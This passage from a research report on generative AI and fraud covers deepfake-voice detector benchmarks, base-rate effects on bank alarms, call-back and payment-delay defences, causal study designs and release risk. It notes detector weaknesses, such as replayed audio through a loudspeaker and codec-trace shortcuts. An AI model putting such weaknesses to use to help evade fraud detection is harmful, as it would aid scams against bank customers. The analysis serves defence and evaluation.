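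A bank that uses a detector has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of fakes that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real recordings that do. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. Researchers often compare detectors by a single number, the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the false-alarm rate. A detector with an equal error rate of 5 per cent would, at that threshold, miss 50 of 1,000 fakes and flag 50 of 1,000 real recordings.

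*A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) prefers the equal error rate to plain accuracy, which can mislead when a test contains far more of one kind of recording. About 80 per cent of the recordings in one well-known test are fake, so software that called everything fake would be about 80 per cent accurate. A weakness of the equal error rate is that researchers can find the right threshold only after they know which recordings are fake.

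### From ASVspoof 5 to the newest tests

That test comes from ASVspoof 5, the 2024 round of an academic contest in detecting synthetic speech. Its real voices came from a collection of recordings of more than 4,000 people, made on many kinds of device (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). Contributors tuned their speech generators to fool trial detectors, and the final test used 16 attacks that did not appear in the training data. Two established detectors had equal error rates above 29 per cent. The best entry that used only the contest's training data reached 8.6 per cent, and the best that could use outside data reached 2.6 per cent.

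The contest also showed how much the threshold matters. The winning entry with outside data would have accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers had set in advance. It ranked real speech above fake speech very well, but all its scores fell on the "real" side of that threshold. Rescaling the scores would have fixed this, but a bank that installed such a system without checking the threshold would have had no protection.

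*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on audio that people had flagged as suspicious online during 2024. On an older academic test, three open-source detectors had scored a random fake higher than a random real recording nearly 100 per cent of the time. On the 2024 audio, that fell to about 51 per cent on average, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The best commercial detector classified 89 per cent of the audio correctly and caught 84 per cent of the fakes. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because when labellers could not tell from a clip's source whether it was real, they called it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

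Commercial detectors have improved quickly since then. The independent Podonos leaderboard tests them on 4,524 short English clips, half of them real, and keeps the answers secret. The best accuracy rose from 98.05 per cent in May 2026 to 99.93 per cent in October. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report the October results for 28 systems in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Their company's detector, ARCAS, came first with three errors.

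Results for the other products varied widely. Hive missed 30.5 per cent of the fakes. Reality Defender caught 96 per cent of the fakes it accepted for analysis, but it also flagged more than half of the real clips. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48 and 63 per cent, where guessing would score 50. A small lender relying on a free detector could therefore have almost no protection against clones of this kind, while a large bank with a good commercial detector would catch nearly all of them.

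Pindrop wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the real clips. Its false-alarm rate on customers' calls must have been much lower in 2024, because it classed fewer than 1 per cent of them as synthetic or replayed. A false-alarm rate measured on one set of recordings is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, although the version or threshold may also have differed.

Companies see their leaderboard results before deciding whether to publish them, so poor ones may never appear. The real clips come from three public collections. One of these also supplied the voices for earlier ASVspoof contests, so some detectors may have been trained on recordings of the same speakers. Podonos has made telephone-quality versions of the clips but has not yet published any results for them.

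*Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the larger ARCAS model on ten public test sets. On ASVspoof 5, the model's equal error rate was 0.14 per cent, about a nineteenth of the 2024 winner's, although the attacks in that test were no longer new. Accuracy was at least 99.69 per cent in all 12 transmission conditions, which included mobile-phone compression and Bluetooth.

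According to *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), which deals with telephone banking, a caller can feed a cloned voice directly into the line or play it through a loudspeaker. Loudspeaker playback seriously weakens the detector ARCAS, which caught 99.8 per cent of the original fakes in the EchoFake test set but only 57.6 per cent after someone had played them aloud and recorded them again.

Fake audio on social media is also difficult to detect. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected 24,529 clips of 180 public figures from seven platforms, in 14 languages. They tested 11 academic detectors, whose equal error rates ranged from 40 to 50 per cent. ARCAS had an equal error rate of 11 per cent. It caught 79 per cent of the fakes and flagged 4 per cent of the real clips, but it caught only ten of the 44 Russian fakes. Lowering its threshold would not help much, because half of the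 fakes it missed scored below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why accuracy falls outside the training data

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) identifies two basic difficulties. A detector's training data may not include clips from the generator that produced a recording, and every detector wrongly flags some genuine speech. Both arise partly because training rewards a detector for using any difference between the real and fake recordings, including accidental ones. If most of the fakes are clean and most of the real recordings are noisy, the detector may learn to treat a quiet background as a sign of fakery.

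One of the ARCAS tests shows this kind of shortcut. It used real sentences in which speech-editing software had replaced a single word. ARCAS caught only about a third of these files, but it caught all of them when the whole file had also passed through the editor's neural codec, which compresses sound into a short code and then rebuilds it. The edits were the same in both versions, so ARCAS must have been responding to traces of the codec.

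This shortcut could harm honest callers. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector that associates such traces with fakes may flag genuine speech from a voice-messaging app. False alarms can also vary with the speaker's language. In a test of eight European languages, ARCAS flagged 22 per cent of real Polish speech, but less than 5 per cent in each of the others.

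Li and colleagues trained the same network on eight collections to separate the effect of the training data from that of the detector's design. The version trained on recordings from ASVspoof's 2019 contest had an equal error rate of 0.15 per cent on that contest's own test, 7 per cent on English clips from YouTube and 49 per cent on the multilingual social media clips. Training on a much larger collection cut the last figure to 28 per cent, which is a large improvement but still too high for the detector to be reliable.

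*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that the gap is permanent, because combinations of devices, languages, compression methods and generators multiply faster than anyone can record them. Researchers also struggle to obtain recordings of banking calls, for legal and practical reasons. Some gap will probably remain, but ARCAS's 11 per cent on the same social media clips suggests that it can shrink considerably.

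Most audio deepfake detectors analyse a complete recording (*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, 2026), but a bank needs an answer while the caller is still on the line.

### A hundred clones in a million calls

Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of them from criminals using cloned voices. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the clones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine callers:

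Clones flagged = 100 × 99% = 99

Genuine callers flagged = 999,900 × 1% = 9,999

Share of alarms that are clones = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

An agent who treated every alarm as fraud would be wrong 99 times out of 100, even though the detector makes the right decision on 99 per cent of calls. The cause is the base rate, which is how common clones are among all calls. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula, in which *p* is the share of items that are fake, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate:

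Share of alarms that are correct = *pD* ÷ (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When fakes are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a case in which one interaction in 1,000 is an attack and the defence stops 90 per cent of attacks. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the share of alarms that are correct from 8 to 47 per cent. Improving detection from 90 to 100 per cent raises it only from 8 to 9 per cent.

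The next table applies ARCAS's actual error rates to the million calls.

| Source of the error rates | Clones caught, out of 100 | Genuine callers flagged | Share of alarms that are clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podonos clips | 100 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 100 | 1,600 | 6% |
| EchoFake, with only the clones played through a loudspeaker | 58 | 600 | 9% |
| Social media clips | 79 | 42,600 | 0.2% |

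A bank's calls probably resemble the first three rows more than the last, but the range is so wide that the bank would need to run a trial on its own calls before planning staffing. Even the best result, the Podonos false-alarm rate, is uncertain because it rests on two or three mistakes among 2,262 real clips. The true rate could be as high as 0.4 per cent, which would mean 4,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

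Contest scores are not designed for such rare attacks. ASVspoof 5's main score assumes that 5 per cent of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting real speech. Under those assumptions, one percentage point of false alarms counts 1.9 times as much as one percentage point of missed fakes. If only one call in 10,000 were fake and the ten-to-one weighting stayed the same, a point of false alarms would count about 1,000 times as much as a point of missed fakes. A detector that ranks first in the contest might therefore not be the best choice for a bank.

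A second check makes the alarms much more useful. Suppose the bank calls every flagged customer back on the number it has on file, or asks them to approve the request on a registered device. If 95 per cent of the criminals fail this check, and 2 per cent of genuine customers fail it because they have lost their phone or can't answer it, the bank stops 94 clones and turns away 200 genuine customers instead of 9,999. About one refusal in three is correct. At three minutes each, the 10,098 checks take about 505 hours.

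The bank can save most of that time by checking only risky requests, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests. Suppose 20,000 of the million callers ask to change their contact details or move a large sum, and 80 of the 100 clones are among them.

| Policy for the 20,000 risky calls | Clones stopped | Genuine customers turned away | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call back only if the detector raises an alarm | 75 | 4 | 14 hours |
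| Call back everyone, with no detector | 76 | About 400 | 1,000 hours |

On these assumptions, the detector stops almost as many clones as calling everyone back, with a small fraction of the work. But call-backs would also stop most human impostors, whom the detector misses and who are a much larger problem. On Pindrop's figures for 2024, a million calls would include about 1,670 frauds, and only about 15 of them would involve a machine-generated voice.

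### Recognising the scam instead of the voice

Software can also look for signs of a scam in what people say or write. A language model could read a message or call transcript and judge whether someone is pressing the customer to pay. This should work against human scammers as well as cloned voices. According to FedPayments Improvement, one of the main differences between generative models and earlier tools is that generative models can combine free text and recordings with transaction data and suggest why a payment looks wrong. Its article gives no detection or false-alarm rates for these uses.

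The usefulness of a language model as a scam checker depends heavily on what share of the messages it checks are scams. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of scam messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine ones. People who paste a message into a chatbot are already suspicious, so perhaps half of those messages are scams. In that case, about 95 per cent of the messages it flags would be scams. If a phone checked every incoming message, perhaps one in 1,000 would be a scam, and only about 2 per cent of the flagged messages would be scams.

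| | Messages people paste in | All incoming messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages checked | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scams among them | 500 | 1,000 |
| Scams flagged | 475 | 950 |
| Genuine messages flagged | 25 | 49,950 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 95% | 2% |

The same model is therefore helpful to people who ask it about a suspected scam, but it raises too many false alarms for automatic screening, which needs a far lower false-alarm rate. When people ask for advice, missing a scam is the more serious mistake. The model would tell 25 suspicious people that a scam looked safe, and some of them might pay because of that answer. OpenAI has not published the false-alarm rate or the miss rate for the scam checks that people make with ChatGPT.

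On a phone call, a warning also has to come early, because it helps very little once the customer has read out a passcode. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) tests a system that updates its estimate of fraud risk from the speech during the call. It made useful predictions before the calls ended, but the English test calls followed scripts and used synthetic voices, without the interruptions and background noise of a real conversation. The experiment also did not measure how long after the start of the fraud the warning came. Because of false alarms, the paper recommends human review or a set policy instead of blocking calls automatically.

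### Defences already in use

Google has put this kind of warning on phones. *Why AI-powered cyber fraud is winning* (Kaganovich and Stone, 2026), written by two Google employees, describes ten of the company's defences. One, Scam Detection, analyses the pattern of a phone conversation and warns the user during the call. The analysis happens on the phone, and Google says it never saves what people say. A similar feature in Google Messages looks for conversations that start harmlessly and slowly lead to a request for money. Kaganovich and Stone call the technology "on-device AI", which could mean generative or predictive models.

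Another feature deals with callers who persuade people to share their screen. If the caller's number is not in the user's contacts and the user opens a participating financial app while sharing, Android can show a warning, pause for 30 seconds and offer to end the call. Google hopes the pause will break the sense of urgency the caller creates.

Both ideas are sensible, but Kaganovich and Stone do not report how many scams either feature stopped or how many ordinary calls it interrupted. The only detection rate they give is that Gmail blocks 99 per cent of spam. That figure does not count genuine emails blocked by mistake, and much spam is advertising rather than fraud.

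Google could measure the effect of the warnings in a randomised trial by switching on Scam Detection for a random half of willing users and comparing how much money each half lost. If one user in 1,000 would otherwise lose money and the warnings prevented a fifth of those losses, the trial would need roughly 350,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is a large number for a university experiment but not for Google, which makes Android. The trial should measure losses rather than how many people end a call, because a scammer can ring back.

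Payment companies have a longer record, but mostly with predictive models, such as Mastercard's live risk signal and the scoring that British card issuers use. Criminals can also use generative models against these systems. FedPayments Improvement notes that advanced schemes can avoid a suspicious score by imitating a customer's normal transactions.

Bots that waste scammers' time are a clearer use of generative models by defenders. In TPG's Australian trial, Apate.AI's bots took up seven months of scammers' time, or about 5,100 hours if those months were counted round the clock. At the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour that Heiding and colleagues used for phishing, the lost labour is worth about $28,000, and trafficked workers cost their bosses even less. The benefit could be much larger if the bots kept skilled scammers away from people who would have paid, or smaller if the gangs were using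 chatbots to handle the conversations.

| Defence | Type of model | What the published figure measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| British card-fraud checks | Mostly predictive, plus passcodes | Value of fraud stopped and lost | Earlier years |
| Voice checks in British telephone banking | Predictive | Losses | The year before |
| Google's Scam Detection | Google says only "AI" | No result given | – |
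| Android's screen-sharing pause | No model needed for the pause itself | No result given | – |
| Apate.AI's bots | Generative | Scammers' time | Nothing |

None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, and the two that measure money belong to systems that mainly score.

### Checks that work whether or not the voice is real

Some defences don't require anyone to recognise a fake. A call-back tests whether the person has the right phone, and a payee check tests whether the account belongs to the named recipient. A payment delay gives the customer or the bank time to notice a problem.

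| Defence | Human impostor | Cloned voice | Fraudulent seller or investment adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-speech detector | No help | Helps if it recognises the clone | No help unless the voice is synthetic |
| Call-back to a known number | Helps | Helps | No help |
| Payee-name check | Helps | Helps | Little help |
| Payment delay | May help | May help | May help |

Better voice clones may be harder for software to detect, but they don't help a criminal answer a call-back to someone else's phone. To receive the call, the criminal has to take over the number or persuade the bank to change the one on file, and the bank can guard against both without analysing any audio.

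A call-back would probably have exposed both the Fideuram and Arup frauds. A detector on Fideuram's customer service line would not have analyzed the cloned voice, because the fraudsters called the chairman directly.

Call-backs and payee checks do little when the fraudster is the person the victim intends to pay. Such cases accounted for about three-quarters of British authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2025. For example, a victim who calls back a fake investment adviser will reach the same fraudster. A synthetic-speech detector also does little, because the victim has never heard the adviser speak in another voice and the adviser may be communicating by text.

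That leaves payment delays and warnings based on the conversation. A 30-second pause may be enough to make someone reconsider just after a frightening call from a supposed policeman, but it is unlikely to change the mind of someone who has been in love with the scammer for three months. A delay of a day or two would let the bank examine the receiving account and talk to the customer, but the scammer could use a chatbot to coach the customer throughout that time at almost no cost. Longer delays would also hold up genuine payments, such as a house buyer's deposit, so banks have good reason to reserve them for large transfers to new payees.

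## Isolating the effect of generative models

Isolating the effect of generative models requires an estimate of how much fraud there would have been without them. Nobody appears to have published one for net fraud losses, meaning the losses the models cause minus those they prevent. The closest studies measure reports of online crime and the star ratings in online reviews. Researchers could apply the same designs to fraud losses if they had better data.

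### Before and after ChatGPT

The simplest design compares fraud before and after a model's release. It assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. According to The Decoder, the security company SlashNext reported a 1,265 per cent rise in malicious phishing emails since the fourth quarter of 2022 and linked it to generative AI. ChatGPT came out in that quarter, so the figure includes no earlier trend for comparison.

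Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, did estimate an earlier trend. They used weekly counts from two public reporting sites, AbuseIPDB, which lists internet addresses involved in attacks, and Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. For each site they fitted this equation:

Reports in a week = *a* + *b* × weeks since the start + *c* × (0 before the release, 1 after) + *d* × weeks since the release

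Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the trend before the release, *c* is the jump at the release and *d* is any change in the trend afterwards. The estimated jump was 1.12 million extra address reports a week on AbuseIPDB and 722 extra scam reports a week on Chainabuse. These are increases of roughly a quarter on AbuseIPDB and three-quarters on Chainabuse over the levels projected from the earlier trends.

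A jump in the week of the release is odd, because criminals would have needed time to learn the new tool. Other events may be responsible. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out, which might have led more people to report crypto scams. When Luu and Samuel allowed for the price of Bitcoin and for the link between one week's count and the next, the Chainabuse jump was still about 700 reports, but the plausible range was 58 to 1,342.

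The jump on AbuseIPDB may also have been temporary. Luu and Samuel call the later decline of 16,670 reports a week trivial next to the jump, but after 47 weeks it would have cancelled about 70 per cent of the increase. The estimate is too uncertain, however, to show that the jump faded at all. Both sites count reports rather than money, and many of the attacks reported to AbuseIPDB are not fraud. A site that gains users will also receive more reports. Luu and Samuel had no comparison series to rule out such explanations, and they advise caution about cause and effect.

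*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam texts that people posted on Reddit, found that scams asking the recipient to reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread. But phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for sending scam messages and building fake websites, also became more common in that period. Comparing kinds of text might separate the two effects, because kits should mostly help scams that send people to a fake website, and chatbots should mostly help those that depend on conversation.

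Researchers also need to know when criminals started using the new tools. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) counted references to AI in fraud discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum. These references rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards. Part of this rise was inevitable, because the most common search term was "ChatGPT", a word that wasn't in use before the product was named. The discussion was also concentrated in the forum's hacking section rather than its fraud section. Such counts can help date criminals' interest in AI, but they don't measure how much money criminals made from it.

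A ban offers the same comparison in reverse. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) compares programmers in Italy, which blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, with programmers in France and Austria. The Italian programmers became less likely to release new software. The ban would be less useful for studying fraud, because scammers outside Italy kept their access while Italians who wanted to check a suspicious message lost theirs. The comparison would therefore mostly measure ChatGPT's value to defenders. Four weeks is also short, since victims may take months to discover a scam.

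### Adding a comparison group

Events such as a recession or a change in the law can ruin a before-and-after study. A comparison group helps if those events affect it too. Economists call this design difference-in-differences:

Estimated effect = change in the exposed group − change in the unexposed group

A difference-in-differences comparison assumes that, without the model, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the model's release.

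Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, used this design to look for AI-written reviews on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. The exposed group was unverified reviews, which anyone can post, and the comparison group was verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed purchase or experience. Lerman and colleagues compared the two groups in the week before and the week after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI released a model or cut a price. The sample contained 2.8 million reviews of about 72,000 companies.

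After these dates, the share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. New models accounted for these changes, and price cuts had little effect. The two groups' ratings had moved together in the week before. Lerman and colleagues suggest that some firms were using AI to attack competitors. Trustpilot may also have been better at removing fake praise than fake complaints.

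The design is much better than a before-and-after comparison, but there are reasons to doubt that AI caused the change. Lerman and colleagues expected AI-written reviews to resemble each other more, yet they measured no significant change in similarity. At OpenAI's prices in early 2023, a review of average length already cost about a hundredth of a cent to generate, so it is unclear why a better model would produce a wave of fake complaints within days. The analysis also treats the companies as independent, although the same ten dates apply to all of them. If something else upset unverified reviewers on two or three of those dates, adding thousands more companies would not remove the error.

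Even if the estimate is right, it measures only a change in ratings. To estimate the fraud loss, researchers would also need to know how many people the fake reviews misled and how much money those people lost because of them.

### British scams with the same comparison

British figures for authorised push payment (APP) fraud show how much the result depends on which groups are compared. Losses to malicious payees rose 35 per cent, from £323.9 million in 2024 to £437.2 million in 2025, while losses to malicious redirection fell 13 per cent, from £160.1 million to £139.3 million. A researcher could treat either category as the one exposed to generative models, because chatbots mostly suit payee scams and voice cloning mostly suits redirection.

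| Category treated as exposed to AI | 2025 losses if it had followed the other category | Actual 2025 losses | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee scams, because of chatbots | £282m | £437m | £155m more fraud |
| Redirection scams, because of voice cloning | £216m | £139m | £77m less fraud |

The same four numbers therefore make AI look harmful or helpful, depending on a label the researcher chose in advance. Neither result shows a causal effect, because neither category is free of AI. Fraudsters can use a language model to write a fake invoice or a cloned voice to promote an investment. ChatGPT had also been available for two years by 2024, so the comparison could at best measure the effect of newer models or wider use.

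Other changes also affected the categories differently. Payee-name checks and warnings about calls from fake bank staff mainly reduce redirection. Criminals may respond by switching to another scam. If a gang that used to take £10 million by impersonating banks takes the same amount through fake investments instead, total fraud stays the same but the gap between the categories widens by £20 million.

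Late discovery of investment scams explains some of the rise in payee scams, but probably not all of it. Investment scams accounted for more than half of the increase, but payee losses excluding them still rose by 30 per cent.

Comparing losses over a longer period gives somewhat better evidence that chatbots made payee scams worse. Losses in the two categories were roughly equal from 2020 to 2022, then diverged after ChatGPT's release, and by 2025 payee losses were more than three times as large. However, better defences against impersonation would produce the same pattern, and three annual figures are too few to establish that the categories normally move together. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) used six years of data from before ChatGPT's release to study whether people had picked up words that ChatGPT uses especially often.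 Its method also required a comparison group that the release had not affected, which is hard to find in fraud.

Comparing narrower groups of scams removes some of the problems. Invoice scams and impersonation of police or bank staff are both forms of redirection, and payee-name checks apply to both. Voice cloning should matter more for impersonation, because fake police and bank staff often phone, while invoice scams usually involve email. In 2025, losses to invoice scams fell by 4 per cent and losses to police and bank impersonation fell by 18 per cent. A large increase in voice-clone fraud would produce the opposite pattern, but public warnings about fake bank staff could have outweighed its effect.

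### Languages that scammers could not write

Language is a more promising way to define exposure, because it protected some people from foreign scammers more than others. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) gives the example of Switzerland, where people in the French-speaking part ignored phishing emails in standard German, and German speakers were suspicious of senders who claimed to be local but wrote without Swiss turns of phrase. Generative models can now imitate the language and the local style.

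A study could compare fraud losses among speakers of a language that few scammers could write well before generative models with losses among speakers of one that many scammers already knew. This assumes that both groups' losses would have followed the same trend without the models, which is more plausible if the groups use the same banks. In Estonia, for example, Russian-speaking scammers could always approach the Russian-speaking minority, but fewer scammers could write good Estonian. If losses rose by 60 per cent among Estonian speakers and 20 per cent among Russian speakers after translation improved, the estimated effect of removing the language barrier would be the difference of 40 percentage points.

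Generative models do more than that, since they can also help a Russian-speaking scammer send more messages in Russian. If scammers stopped approaching Russian speakers because Estonian speakers had become easier targets, the estimate would be too high. The date of the change is also uncertain, because ordinary translation software was improving before ChatGPT. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 could also have changed how the two groups respond to strangers.

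Defences can also vary by language. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 as a phishing filter. The model wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of genuine emails in English, and an average of 24.1 per cent of the same emails in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The test used only 170 genuine emails in each language, but the gap is large. A company with such a filter might have to make it less strict in Bangla, which would let more scams through even if they were no better written. Researchers would therefore need to record the defences in each language as well as the losses.

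### Introducing a defence at different times

To measure what generative models do for defenders, researchers could study a new defence that banks adopt at different times. Each month they would compare fraud at banks that have it with fraud at banks that don't yet. They would have to assume that the timing of adoption is unrelated to how fraud would otherwise have changed, and that one bank's defence does not affect fraud at another.

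Banks that adopt AI usually differ from other banks, so a simple comparison of the two groups can mislead. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) studied generative AI at 809 American financial institutions and found that adopters performed better than the others. But when it used a method designed to isolate the effect of adoption, it found that adoption lowered return on equity, a measure of profit, by 4.28 percentage points on average. The study did not measure fraud, but the same problem could arise there. If a bank buys a new defence after an unusually bad year, its losses may fall the next year whether or not the defence works.

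Scammers can also move between banks. Suppose two banks each lose £10 million a year and one installs a defence that stops £2 million of its losses. If half of that fraud moves to the other bank, the defended bank loses £8 million and the other loses £11 million. Their losses then differ by £3 million, but total fraud has fallen by only £1 million. Researchers therefore need figures from as many banks as possible, including small ones.

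A regulator or software supplier could solve the timing problem by randomizing the order of adoption. A single bank could also run an experiment by keeping the same predictive fraud model for every payment and giving investigators AI-written case summaries for a random half of the alerts. Any difference in losses, investigation time or wrongly blocked payments would come from the summaries, provided that the time saved on one half did not also speed up work on the other. This would separate the gains due to generative AI from those due to older software, which no bank's published figures have done.

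### Decoys that record every attempt

Loss figures leave out people who hang up on scammers. A decoy is a phone number, email address or online profile that belongs to no real customer, so it can record a scam attempt whether or not it would have worked. A stable set of decoys could show whether attempts became more common after a model's release, and whether messages became more fluent or arrived in new languages. Researchers in Estonia, for instance, could set up matching decoys in Estonian and Russian.

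The design assumes that scammers treat decoys like real people and that the decoys stay equally easy to find. An email address that appears in a data breach may attract more scams every year as criminals resell the list. To avoid mistaking this for a rise in fraud, researchers would have to add new decoys regularly and compare decoys of the same age. They would also have to keep scammers, and the companies whose filters they were testing, from learning which addresses were decoys.

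Generative models make decoys cheaper to run. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluated an AI system that poses as a potential victim. About 49 per cent of its approaches led to a conversation, which lasted an average of 12.2 turns over 10.9 days. But if researchers improve the decoy's chatbot, scammers may keep talking for longer even though their methods have not changed. Some decoys should therefore use fixed replies throughout the study.

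Earlier results are a poor substitute for this control. In *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT* (2023), ChatGPT drew more replies from scammers than a simpler control system did, but the control also did better than it had in earlier research, so something other than ChatGPT must have changed. Comparing ChatGPT only with the earlier results would have exaggerated its benefit.

Decoys cannot measure losses, because no real person decides whether to pay. Their counts of scam attempts would be most useful alongside bank records. If attempts doubled while losses stayed level, people or banks must have become better at stopping scams, or the extra attempts must have been worse.

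### A usable standard for fraud data

All of these designs would work better if banks, platforms and telecoms firms recorded the same things. A workable standard could look like this:

| What to record | How to record it | Error it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Count repeated tries by one criminal against one target as a single attempt, and give the date of first contact | Mistaking retries for more fraud |
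| Successes | Count the attempts in which the criminal obtained money or credit | Treating every click or call as a theft |
| Losses | Record the gross amount and the date of each payment, as well as the date of discovery | Blaming a new model for an old scam |
| Recoveries | Separate money taken back from criminals from refunds paid by banks | Treating a refund as if the criminal had lost the money |
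| Wrongly blocked customers | Count genuine payments and applications refused or delayed, and for how long | Rewarding a bank for blocking everyone |
| Defence cost | Record staff, software and customer-support costs, with generative and predictive models listed separately | Crediting new AI with the work of older software |
| How AI use was established | State the evidence, such as a seized device, an AI company's logs, a forensic test or only the victim's belief | Treating a suspicion as a confirmed case |
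| Audited random sample | Have independent investigators recheck cases chosen at random | Relying on famous cases or a vendor's selection |

The lack of comparable data on attempts is already a problem in Britain. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62 per cent in 2025. APP losses across the industry rose by 19 per cent. The two figures cover different groups of banks, and BioCatch's definition of an attempt may not match the banks' definition of a case, so a comparison is only suggestive. If they did cover the same banks and scams, the average loss per attempt would have fallen by about a quarter, which would be good news for defenders.

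Case records should have a separate field for evidence of AI use, with "unknown" as an option, to distinguish confirmed cases from those that merely mention AI. A mention was enough for the FBI's label. For text, investigators could measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on scam messages from before November 2022, when chatbots wrote hardly any of them.

An audit could be fairly small. British banks recorded 248,070 APP cases in 2025. A random sample of 2,000 would estimate the share involving AI to within about two percentage points, if investigators could classify every case. At four hours a case, the work would take 8,000 hours, or about a year for five people. A few large thefts account for much of the money, so the auditors should sample those more heavily and adjust the totals accordingly.

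In practice, many cases would remain unclear. If the auditors found that 600 of the 2,000 cases involved AI, 400 did not and 1,000 could not be classified, the true share involving AI could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent. That range is wide, but it is more informative than a precise figure based on victims' guesses. The auditors should also check a sample of blocked payments and of allowed payments that drew no complaint, because confirmed fraud cases don't include wrongly blocked customers or unnoticed thefts.

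Britain already has part of the necessary system. Its banks use a shared platform to exchange details of APP cases and help freeze stolen money. UK Finance receives only totals from it, based partly on where victims think the scam began, and does not check the accuracy of individual entries. Adding the missing fields and giving independent auditors access to a random sample would be much easier than building a new national database. Platforms and telecoms firms would still have to supply data on the attempts that never reach a bank.

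## What the evidence implies for releasing generative models

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone has data of that quality. Voice cloning is a good test case because several companies have built similar models and made very different choices about releasing them.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Most fraud would happen with or without any one model, so total losses are a poor guide to a release decision. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for looking at marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause without it. They wrote their six-step framework for open-weight models, but it also works for hosted models, which stay on the developer's servers.

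| Step | What to establish | For voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | A scammer phones a pensioner as her grandson, or a gang phones a banker as his lawyer |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens anyway | Human impostors, forged messages, stolen security answers |
| Existing defences | What already stops it | Call-backs, payee-name checks, speech detectors |
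| Marginal risk | What the model adds, given those risks and defences | More convincing calls, or the same calls for less work |
| Ease of defence | How cheaply defenders could adapt | Banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity |
| Uncertainty | What the analysis assumes | How many criminals would find another tool |

British bank data give a rough idea of the existing risk from voice cloning. In 2025 criminals took £98 million by impersonating police, bank staff, chief executives and others, and £7.9 million through telephone banking. Even if all of these thefts had involved a cloned voice, the total would be £106 million, or about 8 per cent of recorded fraud losses. The true figure is surely much lower, because someone posing as a police officer doesn't need to sound like a particular person. But the total leaves out voices cloned to promote investments, and thefts that never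 reached the banks' records.

The marginal risk of releasing a voice-cloning model depends on the baseline. The risk could be large compared with a world without voice cloning, since clones fooled Barrington and colleagues' listeners far more often than similar-sounding strangers did. But one more model of the same quality adds little to today's risk, because anyone can already download software that clones a voice from three seconds of audio. A new model would add more if it worked well in a language that earlier models handled badly, or if scammers could use it without installing anything. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend comparing an open release with a hosted service, without assuming that the hosted service is safe.

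Banks can adapt their own phone lines fairly cheaply. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) recommends phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts. Private calls, such as the one to Fideuram's chairman, are harder to protect, and most families have no procedure for checking who is calling.

Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce, and little in automated searches for software flaws. They also scored seven published studies of misuse against the framework's steps and found six incomplete. The 2019 voice-cloning study by Ovadya and Whittlestone was clear about the threat and its own assumptions, but only partly covered the other four steps and hardly compared open models with other technology. An incomplete study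 does not show that the risk is small. Later experiments have measured how well cloned voices fool listeners, but not how much voice cloning has added to fraud losses.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle a release decision, because it has no way to weigh benefits against harm and covers only risks that someone has already thought of. Judging releases one at a time also allows small harms to add up. If developers accept any release that adds less than £5 million to annual losses, ten releases that each add £3 million would all pass and together add £30 million.

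### When criminals switch tools

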